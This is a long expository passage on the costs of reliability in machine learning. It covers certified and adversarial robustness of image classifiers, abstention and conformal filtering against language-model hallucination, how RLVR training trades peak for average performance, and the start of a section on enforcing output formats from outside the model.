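Researchers usually measure robust accuracy by running a set of attacks and counting the pictures that the classifier still labels correctly. The result is not a guarantee, because a better attack may lower the score later. This has happened repeatedly, and Tsipras and colleagues note that many proposed defences turned out to be ineffective. Certified robustness requires a proof that no permitted change to a given picture alters the label the classifier gives it. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that are labelled correctly and have such a proof. For any one network, the true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack.

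A certificate proves that an adversary can't change a classifier's answer to a new picture with a small perturbation, but it doesn't prove that the answer is right. A classifier that answers "cat" for every picture is perfectly robust, but it is right only 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. The owner of a certified classifier has to rely on test results to estimate how often its answers are correct.

Checking a network exactly is hard because a small change to the picture can switch some of its units on or off. A common type of unit adds up its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive (on), and zero otherwise (off). If we knew which units were on, the whole network would reduce to a simple linear formula, which a computer can check quickly. But if 50 units could go either way, there are up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a quadrillion. Good verifiers can rule out many of these together, though not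 always enough to finish the check.

Units of this type can also compute logical operations. For example, if x and y are each 0 or 1, a unit that computes max(0, x + y − 1) outputs 1 only when both are 1. A network can therefore encode any logical formula, so checking it can be as hard as the problem about formulas in Yao's *The Alignment Trap*. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) notes that computing robust accuracy is NP-hard in general, so a fast method for it would also solve a large class of hard problems. Even approximating it well is difficult.

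Developers can avoid the hardest cases by designing a network so that none of its label scores changes by more than the picture does. Suppose such a network gives "cat" a score of 5.0 and "dog", the next highest, a score of 4.0. A change of size 0.4 can lower the "cat" score by at most 0.4 and raise the "dog" score by at most 0.4, so "cat" still scores higher by at least 0.2. The proof takes one subtraction per picture, but a network may be safe against larger changes than this calculation can prove.

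Another approach, certified training, uses a verifier to compute an upper limit on the penalty that any permitted change could cause, and adjusts the parameters to lower that limit. The resulting networks are easy to verify, but they have to satisfy the verifier's pessimistic estimates as well as the actual requirement, so their ordinary accuracy suffers much more than with adversarial training. By 2024, such methods typically certified only about a third of CIFAR-10 test pictures for changes of up to 8/255, and they correctly labelled little more than half of the unaltered pictures.

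Much of this additional loss probably comes from the method. Yang and colleagues observed that networks whose scores can change only slowly were not flexible enough in practice. But slow change alone doesn't rule out high accuracy, because the scores in their own nearest-class classifier also change slowly, and that classifier would be perfectly accurate if the classes were far enough apart.

### The loss in recent systems

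In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) measured how much accuracy networks lose through adversarial training, because papers on robust networks seldom report how accurate the same network would be without it. He took 186 models, the newest from 2024, from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests all its models with the same strong attacks. For 90 of them, he found the ordinary accuracy of an undefended network with exactly the same architecture. The last column of the table uses only these 90.

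| Pictures and limit | Average ordinary accuracy | Average robust accuracy | Average loss of ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per number | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 in total distance | 91.8% | 76.4% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per number | 66.6% | 32.1% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per number | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

CIFAR-100 has 100 classes and ImageNet has 1,000, so their pictures are harder to tell apart. The losses are averages over strong and weak methods. For ImageNet, Bunzel used undefended networks' results from an older training recipe, so a modern comparison might show a larger loss. One robust ImageNet model beat its undefended counterpart by 0.4 points, possibly because of a better recipe.

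The best robust models lose less accuracy. The most robust one on CIFAR-10 has an accuracy of 93.6% on unchanged pictures and a robust accuracy of 75.3%. The first figure is higher than that of the undefended network Tsipras and colleagues used in 2018, but ordinary classifiers have also improved, and the best reaches 99.5%.

Researchers are still finding small improvements. In *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, presented at the computer vision conference ICCV, Wang and Liu (2025) question a common explanation of the loss of accuracy. According to that explanation, adversarial training fails on some pictures because the network has not yet learned to ignore an attacker's changes. Wang and Liu found that attacks on an adversarially trained network changed its scores less for pictures on which the defence failed than for those on which it worked.

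They conclude that the training enforces constant scores too strongly and leaves the boundary between classes too close to some pictures. The comparison alone doesn't establish this, since scores might also change less for pictures that are ambiguous to begin with. Their remedy is to make the scores change steadily, so that half of a perturbation has half the effect. When they added this to a leading method on CIFAR-10, ordinary accuracy rose from 85.3% to 86.8% and robust accuracy from 54.8% to 55.0%. The original method must have caused the loss of those 1.5 points of ordinary accuracy, because recovering them required no sacrifice of robustness. The remedy doesn't always work. With another method, MART, a smaller network's ordinary accuracy fell from 77.9% to 75.4%, while its robust accuracy rose by only 0.3 points.

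Another ICCV paper from 2025, *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* by Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, examined networks that nobody had trained to resist attacks. The researchers took a network trained on 14 million general pictures and trained it further on smaller, specialised collections. They used seven training methods to produce 231 models, which they tested repeatedly during training with changes of at most 1/255. On Caltech-256, a collection of pictures of everyday objects, ordinary accuracy rose to about 90% within 1,000 training steps. Robust accuracy reached about 25% after 400 steps and then fell to about 10%.

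This pattern fits the explanation by Tsipras and colleagues. The networks may have first used general features from their earlier training, then gained their last few points of accuracy from fainter patterns that an adversary can reverse. The decline was gentlest on CIFAR-10 and much steeper on datasets that require finer distinctions, such as those between 200 species of bird. It also varied with the training method, so the task alone does not determine it. The study doesn't measure how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, because it used none.

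Li and colleagues also tested the networks on pictures in a different style from the training pictures, such as sketches after training on photographs. Accuracy on these pictures rose along with ordinary accuracy and then levelled off. A network that does better on unfamiliar styles therefore need not be less accurate on ordinary pictures, even if making a network resistant to deliberate attack makes it less accurate.

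### How much of the loss is inherent?

The best CIFAR-10 model has an ordinary accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of about 75% under the leaderboard's attacks. Requiring that much robustness can therefore lower the best achievable ordinary accuracy by at most 6.4 points, even if a perfect classifier is possible. In 2018, Tsipras and colleagues lost 12.6 points of ordinary accuracy through adversarial training with the same limit, and reached a robust accuracy of only 42%. At least 6.2 points of that loss must have come from the method, the data or the size of the network.

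There is no matching lower bound, because the theorem proves a loss only for its artificial task and nobody has shown that photographs satisfy its premises. Some inherent loss seems likely for small, blurred pictures, where a faint pattern may be the only evidence that an animal is a cat and not a dog. But people can easily name the object in most perturbed pictures, which suggests that the pictures contain strong evidence that networks haven't yet learned to rely on. The inherent loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 at this level of robustness is therefore between zero and about six points.

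Much less is known about stricter requirements. No model on the leaderboard comes close to 95% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at this limit, so there is no working example to calculate a bound from. There is also no such example for the requirement that a model be proven robust on nearly every picture.

Whether the present loss of accuracy is worth accepting depends on how often attacks occur. The best ordinary classifier is right on 99.5% of unchanged pictures and almost none under attack, while the most robust one is right on 93.6% and 75.3%. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the robust classifier is the better choice only when an adversary has altered more than about 7% of the pictures. Yang and colleagues point out that a self-driving car will mostly encounter ordinary street signs, so its designers may be tempted to do without robustness. But an attacker can choose the pictures on which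 a mistake does the most harm, and a filter for banned images may face attacks constantly.

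## Can a language model make fewer false statements without answering less?

A language model can reply that it doesn't know, which researchers call abstention. A model that always abstains makes no false statements but is useless, so the relevant measure is how many right answers a model gives up for each error it avoids. Many of language models' errors are hallucinations, plausible falsehoods presented as fact, such as an invented title for someone's doctoral thesis.

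### Errors and coverage

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions that each have one right answer.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right among attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |

A leaderboard that counts only right answers ranks o4-mini above gpt-5-thinking-mini. Suppose instead that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points and declining earns nothing. Per 100 questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini then scores 22 − 26c and o4-mini scores 24 − 75c, so gpt-5-thinking-mini does better whenever c is above 2/49, or about 0.04. At c = 1, the scores are −4 and −51, and a model that declined every question would beat both with a score of 0.

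Both models date from 2025, so their error rates are a poor guide to newer systems. But any model that can abstain has to choose which questions to decline, and plotting its errors against the number of questions it answers gives a curve. Suppose a model is given 400 questions in four groups of 100, and it has a 98% chance of answering correctly in the first group, 80% in the second, 40% in the third and 4% in the fourth. If it can tell the groups apart, it should start with the easiest group and work towards the hardest.

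| Groups answered | Coverage | Right answers | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25% | 98 | 2% |
| First two | 50% | 178 | 11% |
| First three | 75% | 218 | 27% |
| All four | 100% | 222 | 44.5% |

Declining to answer the last group avoids 96 errors and loses only four right answers. A model with the same knowledge that couldn't tell the groups apart would get about 44.5% of its answers wrong, however many questions it answered. If it answered a random half of the questions, it would get about 111 right instead of 178.

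### How imitating text leads to false statements

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain mathematically where many of the errors come from. Georgia Tech announced that the paper, later titled *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations*, would appear in *Nature*. The proof is about base models, which have learned to imitate a large body of text but have not yet been trained further to become chatbots. It assumes that the text contains no errors, since errors in the text would only lead the model to make more.

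The researchers show that producing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. They turn a base model into a judge that has to sort texts into true and false. Half of the texts come from the same distribution as the training data, and half are picked at random from all plausible false texts. If there are E plausible false texts, the judge accepts a text when the base model's probability of producing it is above 1/E. With V true texts, the result is

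error rate of the base model ≥ 2 × error rate of the judge − V/E − δ.

Here δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted texts and the share of the training distribution that they make up. The proof is short:

1. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts a share f of the false texts. Each of them has a probability above 1/E, so the model produces one of them with a probability of at least f.
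2. Suppose the judge also rejects true texts that make up a share m of the training distribution. The model then gives the rejected texts a total probability of at least m − δ.
3. Each rejected text has a probability of at most 1/E, so the true ones among them account for at most V/E. The remaining probability, at least m − δ − V/E, belongs to false texts.
4. The model's error rate is therefore at least f + m − V/E − δ. Since the judge sees true and false texts equally often, its own error rate is (f + m)/2.

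Suppose a person's birthday never appears in the training data. One date is true and the other 364 are false. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the judge's limit of 1/364. The judge therefore rejects every date, which is right for all the false ones and wrong for the true one, so its error rate is one half. With δ = 0, the formula gives the model a minimum error rate of 99.7%, and the model is actually wrong 364 times out of 365.

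The bound is useful only if δ is small, and Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary training makes it so. If the model gave the accepted texts too much or too little total probability, multiplying all their probabilities by one factor and rescaling would improve its training score. Training should already have made such a simple improvement.

For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the researchers estimate the error rate from the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. They build on Alan Turing's method for estimating the chance of meeting something new. If 20 of the last 100 birds a birdwatcher recorded belong to species she has recorded only once, the chance that the next bird is of a new species is roughly 20%. Likewise, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The theorem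 lowers this minimum by (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. For a million examples, the reduction is about 12 percentage points, which lowers the minimum from 20% to about 8%. For a hundred million, it is only about 1.5 points.

#### Why a model that always declines escapes

A model that answers "I don't know" to everything has an error rate of zero, which the bound allows because the model's δ is large. Suppose the training text answers 90% of birthday questions with a date and the other 10% with "I don't know". The model that always declines gives "I don't know" a probability of 100% rather than 10%, so δ is 0.9. The judge built from this model wrongly rejects the true dates, which are 45% of the texts it classifies, and makes no other mistakes. Twice 0.45 minus 0.9 is zero, so the minimum error rate under the bound is zero.

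Such a model imitates its training text badly, so training a base model doesn't produce one. Later training can, because its aim is no longer imitation. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They point out that a developer could easily build a system that uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and declines everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would answer very few questions.

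Theoretical work from 2024 and 2025, by Kleinberg and Mullainathan and by Kalavasis and others, covers models that generalise beyond their training examples. For broad classes of languages, such a model must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. Avoiding all invalid outputs therefore means losing some breadth, but a user who wants one true answer to a question may not need every valid way of answering it.

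### Scores that make guessing worthwhile

When a wrong answer and an abstention both score zero, as on many benchmarks, guessing raises a model's expected score however unsure the model is. Over 3,650 questions about strangers' birthdays, a model that guesses would score about ten points more than one that abstains.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, including tests of science, mathematics and programming. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers to real users' requests from 1 to 10, and "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains some false statements. They think this grading is why hallucinations persist through the later stages of training.

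The incentive is clear, but the paper doesn't measure how strongly it affects developers. Vempala, a co-author, calls the work "entirely theoretical" in his talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it scored two points below o4-mini on accuracy, so a developer can resist the incentive, at least when the loss in accuracy is small.

The researchers' remedy is to penalise wrong answers and to tell the model how large the penalty is. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses k points and declining earns 0. A model that is right with probability p can expect

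p − k(1 − p)

points from answering. This is above zero when p is greater than k/(1 + k). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the examiner sets k/(1 + k) = t, which gives k = t/(1 − t).

| Confidence required (t) | Penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 99 |

Kalai and colleagues give a penalty of 2 for a 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3. A threshold of 0 is the same as ordinary scoring, where every guess is worth making.

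If the examiner doesn't disclose the penalty for wrong answers, no model can score best under every penalty unless it is always right, because larger penalties favor models that decline more often. If the instructions state the confidence threshold for answering, one model can adapt to each threshold. Testers can then repeat the questions with several thresholds and check whether the model declines more often and makes fewer errors as the threshold rises. Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to adopt this scoring because they expect developers to largely ignore a few separate hallucination tests.

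### Removing doubtful claims

A penalty encourages caution but guarantees nothing, because an overconfident model will still answer questions it gets wrong. Conformal methods instead set a confidence threshold based on errors the model has made. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, introduced a version for long answers, which can be partly right. They had GPT-4 split each answer into claims, gave each claim a confidence score and removed those that scored below the threshold.

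Suppose an answer contains five claims with scores of 0.95, 0.80, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.30, and the third and fifth are false. To remove both false claims, the threshold has to be above 0.60. It then also removes the true claim that scored 0.50. A developer who wants at least 90% of answers to be free of false claims can set the threshold as follows:

1. She collects the model's answers to 99 questions and has people check every claim.
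2. For each answer, she finds the lowest threshold that removes all the false claims.
3. She sorts these 99 thresholds from lowest to highest and chooses the 90th.
4. The system then removes every claim below the chosen threshold from its answers to new questions.

If a new question comes from the same source as the other 99, the threshold its answer needs is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and then the chosen threshold removes every false claim. The argument works however bad the confidence scores are, but bad scores lead to a high threshold and very short answers.

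With n checked answers and a permitted failure rate of α, the developer takes the threshold ranked (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This rank can't exceed n, so a failure rate of one in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 checked answers. With fewer, the developer can guarantee that rate only by removing everything.

Mohri and Hashimoto checked GPT-4's answers to three kinds of questions, 50 of each. Their most promising score was based on how often a claim recurred when GPT-4 answered the same question five more times.

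| Task | Answers with no false claim, before | After | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short biographies | about 25% | about 80% | about half |
| Questions typed into Google | about 78% | about 93% | about a quarter |
| Mathematics problems | about 75% | about 90% | about a tenth |

At the 80% level, the method removed about half the claims from most biographies, rather than all the claims from some and none from others. From a Canadian journalist's biography, it removed his date and place of birth and a claim about award nominations, but kept claims about his newspaper, books and teaching. However, one filtered biography in five may still contain a falsehood, and an empty answer counts as free of errors.

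The guarantee also holds only on average over questions. Biographies of obscure people may fail far more than 20% of the time if biographies of famous people fail less often. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes an extension by Cherian and others (2024) that makes the guarantee hold across different groups of prompts.

#### When new questions differ from the old ones

The calibration argument fails if new questions or answers are unlike the checked ones. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, using models that had a reference text for each question, such as a person's Wikipedia page. When they set the threshold using GPT-4's answers and applied it to answers from a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, the share of error-free answers could fall below the promised level. The shortfall was largest in mathematics.

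They also replaced some true claims in the new answers with false ones that a model might plausibly make up. The share of error-free answers dropped sharply. Putting enough of these false claims into the calibration answers as well restored the promised level, but it raised the threshold and left many more answers empty. The scores could not separate the invented claims from the true ones, so the method had to remove both.

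In the biography tests by Chen and colleagues, a small program that checks whether a text supports a claim scored claims at least as well as language models did, with less than a hundredth of the computation. However, the program had the reference text, which makes the task easier than judging a claim from memory. Even so, filtering with any of the scores kept few of the true claims when the required level was high.

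#### Choosing whole answers

Removing claims one by one works better for biographies than for reasoning. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) notes that a step in an argument depends on the steps before it, so a filter can keep a conclusion but remove its justification. One remedy is to keep a step only if the steps it depends on are also kept, but this requires knowing how the steps depend on each other.

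In *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) choose among whole answers without editing them. Their system generates 20 answers to each question and multiplies the confidence scores of the claims in each answer. For example, an answer with ten claims at 0.95 each scores about 0.60. The system keeps the answers whose product exceeds a calibrated threshold, then picks at random from those answers and the option of declining.

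Declining starts with a weight of 0.1, and the 20 answers share the other 0.9. If five answers pass, their combined weight is 0.225, so the system declines with probability 0.1/0.325, or about 31%. If none pass, it always declines. If all 20 pass, it still declines 10% of the time because of the method, not because of gaps in the model's knowledge. A smaller starting weight would reduce this loss, but the theoretical guarantee might then need more than 20 answers per question to hold closely in practice.

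The researchers compared the new method with Mohri and Hashimoto's filter, using the model Llama-3.3-70B on 682 biographies and 500 mathematics problems. Both methods kept errors within the chosen limits. In mathematics, the filter left very many solutions incomplete once the required level reached 60%, while the new method lost completeness more slowly. When the new method did answer, its solutions were more likely to be complete at stricter levels.

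On biographies, which method is better depends on how refusals are valued. The new method's answers were fuller than the filtered ones, but it refused more often, and its average rating was lower when refusals were counted. GPT-5.4 gave these ratings, and human raters might judge differently. When Llama had little information about a person, only refusing could improve reliability, because none of the 20 answers was good enough to choose.

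### Ignorance and poor self-knowledge

The model with four groups of questions shows how much of the loss is unavoidable. If its owner requires that at most 11% of its answers be wrong, the best it can do is answer only the first two groups, which gives 178 right answers instead of 222. Losing the other 44 is unavoidable for a model with that knowledge, because its answers to those questions were guesses and it can't separate the right ones from the wrong ones. A model that couldn't tell the groups apart could meet the requirement only by declining every question. That inability alone would make it lose the other 178 right answers as well.

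No rule for declining can reduce the first loss. A developer can reduce it with more training data or a search engine, which raises the whole curve, but some questions have no answer that anyone could find. The second loss comes from the method, and it can be large. If o4-mini had declined 52% of the SimpleQA questions at random, it would have got about 12% right and 36% wrong. gpt-5-thinking-mini declined the same share and got 22% right and 26% wrong. Part of the difference may come from the newer model's greater knowledge, but most of it probably comes from declining questions it would have got wrong.

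It can be easier for a model to identify questions it can't answer than to learn to answer them. OpenAI gives the example of a small model with no ability in Māori, which can simply decline a question in that language, while a model with some ability has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. Training can also damage this ability to recognise uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues reproduce measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the probabilities it assigned to its answers closely matched its success rate before reinforcement learning, but much less closely afterwards. The later training evidently failed to preserve information the base model had about its own uncertainty.

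To choose which questions to decline, a model must also report higher confidence in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. If it reported 55.5% confidence on all 400 questions, its average confidence would match its success rate exactly but give no basis for choosing. The ability to separate correct answers from wrong ones has stagnated in recent agents on GAIA. Until it improves, a strict limit on errors will remove many true statements along with the false ones.

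## Does training for dependable answers narrow what a model can reach?

A model that declines questions it is unsure about makes fewer errors, but it doesn't get better at answering. Developers can also train a model to be right more often on its first attempt. In mathematics and programming, they often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which helped produce reasoning models such as o1. RLVR usually raises average performance on the kind of problem it trains on. It can also lower peak performance, so that the trained model solves fewer problems than the model it started from when both get hundreds of attempts at each problem.

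### Rewarding answers that pass a check

RLVR needs problems whose answers a program can check, for instance by comparing a number with the known solution or by running unit tests. A common version, GRPO, repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, often eight.
2. The program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of the eight answers are right, each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.
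4. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make answers with positive scores more likely and answers with negative scores less likely.

If all eight answers are wrong, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This happens about 6% of the time for a problem the model solves in 30% of its attempts, and about 85% of the time for one it solves in 2%. The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so training on the easier one can meanwhile change how it approaches the harder one.

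Suppose that training raises the success rate on the easier problem from 0.30 to 0.90, and that the rare successes on the harder one disappear, taking its rate from 0.02 to 0. The averages over both problems are then as follows:

| Attempts per problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 0.498 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.50 |

The trained model is far better with one attempt, but the original model overtakes it at seven. With a hundred attempts, the original model almost certainly solves the easier problem and has an 87% chance of solving the harder one.

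### Where the curves cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this crossing in real models. They compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and image-based problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems in 128 attempts than its trained version. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

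A model with hundreds of attempts might reach the right number by luck. To check for this, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The original model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The curves also crossed in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

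Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, without teaching it new ones. As evidence, they showed that the original model gave a high probability to the trained model's answers, but they checked this on only two competition problems. They also tested whether the trained model solved fewer problems just because its answers varied too little. Generating its answers with more randomness helped slightly, but it still solved fewer problems than the original.

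Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports a similar crossing for a 14-billion-parameter model. Its pass@1 rose by 2.1 points, while its pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633, or from 20 solved problems to 19 on a 30-problem test. Verma cancelled a longer training run because of the result, but acknowledges that the test was too small for a precise estimate. A difference of one problem could easily be chance, so the experiment adds little to the earlier evidence.

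### Why rare solutions disappear

The losses seem to fall mainly on problems that the original model rarely solves. In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Zhou (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics in three separate runs. Average pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 25.1%, while overall pass@256 fell only from 69.1% to 68.3%, about as much as the runs differed from one another. But pass@256 fell by 39 points on problems that the original model solved in fewer than 10% of attempts but had more than a 40% chance of solving within 256 attempts. The exact size of this loss is doubtful, because the paper reports 654 lost problems in this group but only 201 among all problems.

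Zhou argues that the model seldom produces a right answer to such a problem during training, so there is usually nothing to reinforce. Meanwhile, updates from other problems make the model more likely to use its usual approach. Once the rare solution no longer appears in any group of eight answers, training can't bring it back.

Chance can contribute to the same process. Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, simulated a model that chooses among 300 answers, including two families of correct ones. Even when both families started equally likely and earned the same reward, one tended to crowd out the other because small samples happened to contain more of it. In 832 of a larger set of 900 runs, some with families of unequal size, one family became so rare that a sample contained less than one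 of its answers on average. Only 2.6% of those families recovered within the next 200 updates. Losing one correct method does no harm on the simulated problem, but a real model might need that method for a different problem.

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) attribute diversity collapse to training that continues after it has stopped being useful. They trained a mathematics model on about 7,500 problems for 20 passes. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, its average pass@1 on two difficult tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

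Most of the updates could hardly have helped pass@256 in any case. If a model solves a problem with probability p, a small increase in p raises pass@k by

k(1 − p)^(k−1)

times as much. For k = 256, this factor is about 150 when p is 0.002 and about 1.5 when p is 0.02. When p is one in eight, it is practically zero, because 256 attempts are already almost certain to succeed. A problem with even one right answer among eight therefore usually has little left to gain. Training on it can still make the model's habits narrower, at the expense of other problems.

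### Training that keeps or extends a model's reach

If the loss comes from how developers train models, a different method should reduce it. Chen and colleagues gave more weight to problems the model was failing. In their main experiments, the model answered each problem eight times. A problem had a weight of 6 if no answers were right, about 2 if one was right, and 0 if four or more were right. When all eight answers were wrong, the algorithm made them less likely, which made other answers more likely.

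Zhou's remedy also starts with eight answers to each problem, but from the original model. If at least one is right, training on that problem proceeds as usual. If none is, the algorithm only keeps the model close to its original behaviour there.

Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, replaced GRPO with an evolution strategy, which makes many slightly altered copies of a model by adding random numbers to its parameters. It scores each copy's answers, then moves the model towards the alterations that scored well. The researchers trained three small models on school mathematics and gave each six tests. In 15 of the 18 comparisons, both pass@16 and pass@32 were lower after GRPO than before it. Evolution strategies did better than GRPO on average at pass@16 and pass@32 but gained less at pass@1, where one model's average fell from 60.1% to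 59.6%.

On harder mathematics, with a different model, GRPO did not lower average pass@32. The best pass@32 result came from training with an evolution strategy for the first half and GRPO for the second. The table gives pass@1 followed by the score with many attempts.

| Study and test | Before training | GRPO | Changed recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, MATH-500 (pass@1, pass@256) | 64.5%, 96.2% | 77.5%, 93.0% | 75.6%, 96.6% |
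| Chen and colleagues, AIME 2025 (pass@1, pass@256) | 7.4%, 53.3% | 10.8%, 46.7% | 9.9%, 63.3% |
| Zhou, Omni-MATH (pass@1, pass@256) | 10.2%, 69.1% | 25.1%, 68.3% | 29.0%, 73.0% |
| Ba and colleagues, average of four tests (pass@1, pass@32) | 47.7%, 77.4% | 52.9%, 78.0% | 52.3%, 79.2% |

In every row, the changed recipe keeps most or all of GRPO's gain at pass@1 and matches or beats the original model with many attempts. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the rise from 53.3% to 63.3% is a difference of three problems. Li and colleagues tried another remedy: they stored varied correct answers from the original model and trained on them again when the model became less likely to produce them. This did slightly better than GRPO in a model with half a billion parameters, but they tested it with at most eight attempts, too few to show what happens to very rare solutions.

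Some of these gains may come from solutions the original model could not find at all. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written solutions, raised its scores across the whole range of attempts. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, combined a little distillation with RLVR. They gave a model 256 attempts at each training problem to find those at the edge of its ability, trained it on a teacher's solutions to about 20 of these, and continued with GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. Three rounds of this raised average pass@256 across five models by 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The paper also reports 226 newly solved problems, but its counts of unsolved problems don't match its percentages for at least one model.

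Ordinary RLVR can also extend a model's reach without a teacher. In the same experiments, it raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%. Chen and colleagues found that some problems their original model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during ordinary training. More problems became unsolvable, however, which hid the gain in the overall score. When they trained only on problems where none of eight answers was right, pass@256 rose above the original model's on the difficult tests.

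However, a model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. With a success rate of 0.002 per attempt, it would fail all 256 attempts about 60% of the time. Training may therefore have made some existing abilities more reliable when it seems to have added new ones, and the model may still have some abilities it seems to have lost. This hardly matters to a user who can make only 256 attempts.

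### Is the loss inherent?

On any single problem, average and peak performance can't conflict, because raising the success rate p also raises pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts, which is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Average pass@k across problems can fall only if the model gets worse at some problems while it gets better at others.

The aim of RLVR does not require this. Many versions reward right answers but penalise the model for moving far from its original behaviour. In Zhou's formula for the best possible result of such training, the odds of a right answer grow by the same factor on every problem. Raising the chance of a right answer from 0.30 to 0.90 multiplies the odds by 21. The same factor would raise the chance on the harder problem in the earlier example from 0.02 to 0.30. Average pass@1 would then be 0.60 instead of 0.45, and pass@100 would be almost 1. Losing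 the harder problem was therefore a failure even for a developer who cared only about pass@1.

The formula assumes that the model can adjust its behaviour on each problem separately. If it can't identify which method a problem needs, a conflict is unavoidable. Suppose that, for such a model, method A solves 70% of problems and method B solves the other 30%. Always choosing A gives the highest possible pass@1, 0.70, but ten attempts are no better than one. Choosing A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time lowers pass@1 to 0.58 and raises pass@10 to 0.99. The model could achieve both high pass@1 and high pass@10 only if it learned to recognise the right method for each problem.

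The experiments suggest that much of the loss observed so far comes from the particular training methods used. Zhou's modified training beat ordinary GRPO on both measures, so GRPO had not reached the best available compromise. But the method of Chen and colleagues lost one or two points of pass@1 on the tests in the table, and nobody has shown whether a better method could recover them. The experiments used fairly small open models, mostly from the Qwen family, so the balance may differ in the largest systems.

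#### Reliability without a guarantee

A higher pass@1 makes a model more reliable but doesn't guarantee correct answers. The trained model in the two-problem example still answers the harder problem and is wrong every time. RLVR provides no proof or error limit for new problems, and it may not even raise average accuracy on unfamiliar tasks. One model tested by Ba and colleagues fell from 27.6% to 25.0% pass@1 on HotpotQA, a test of factual questions, after training on school mathematics with GRPO. Chen and colleagues add that part of the early gain from RLVR comes from learning to present answers in the form the checker expects.

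Someone who can check answers can avoid the loss in peak performance if the original model is still available. In the two-problem example, 50 attempts with each model would solve about 82% of problems on average, compared with 50% for 100 attempts with the trained model alone. Using all 100 attempts on the original model would raise the average to 93%, but a user who tries the trained model first will usually solve the easier problem right away. Customers of a commercial service often have access only to the trained version, so the developer's choice of training method determines which rare solutions they can still reach.

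## What does it cost to enforce rules from outside the model?

When training gives no guarantee, developers can enforce rules from outside the model, as a speed limiter does in a lorry. A separate program restricts what the model may write or do, and only this small, hand-written program needs a proof. Floridi also favours such hybrid designs. How much performance they lose depends mainly on how much acceptable behaviour the program also blocks.

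### Restricting the form of the output

Software that uses a language model usually needs the output in a fixed format. An online shop's payment system, for instance, might accept a refund only as a record with an order number and an amount. A common format is JSON, which puts named fields between curly brackets. If the model adds a sentence before the record, the payment system may be unable to read it.

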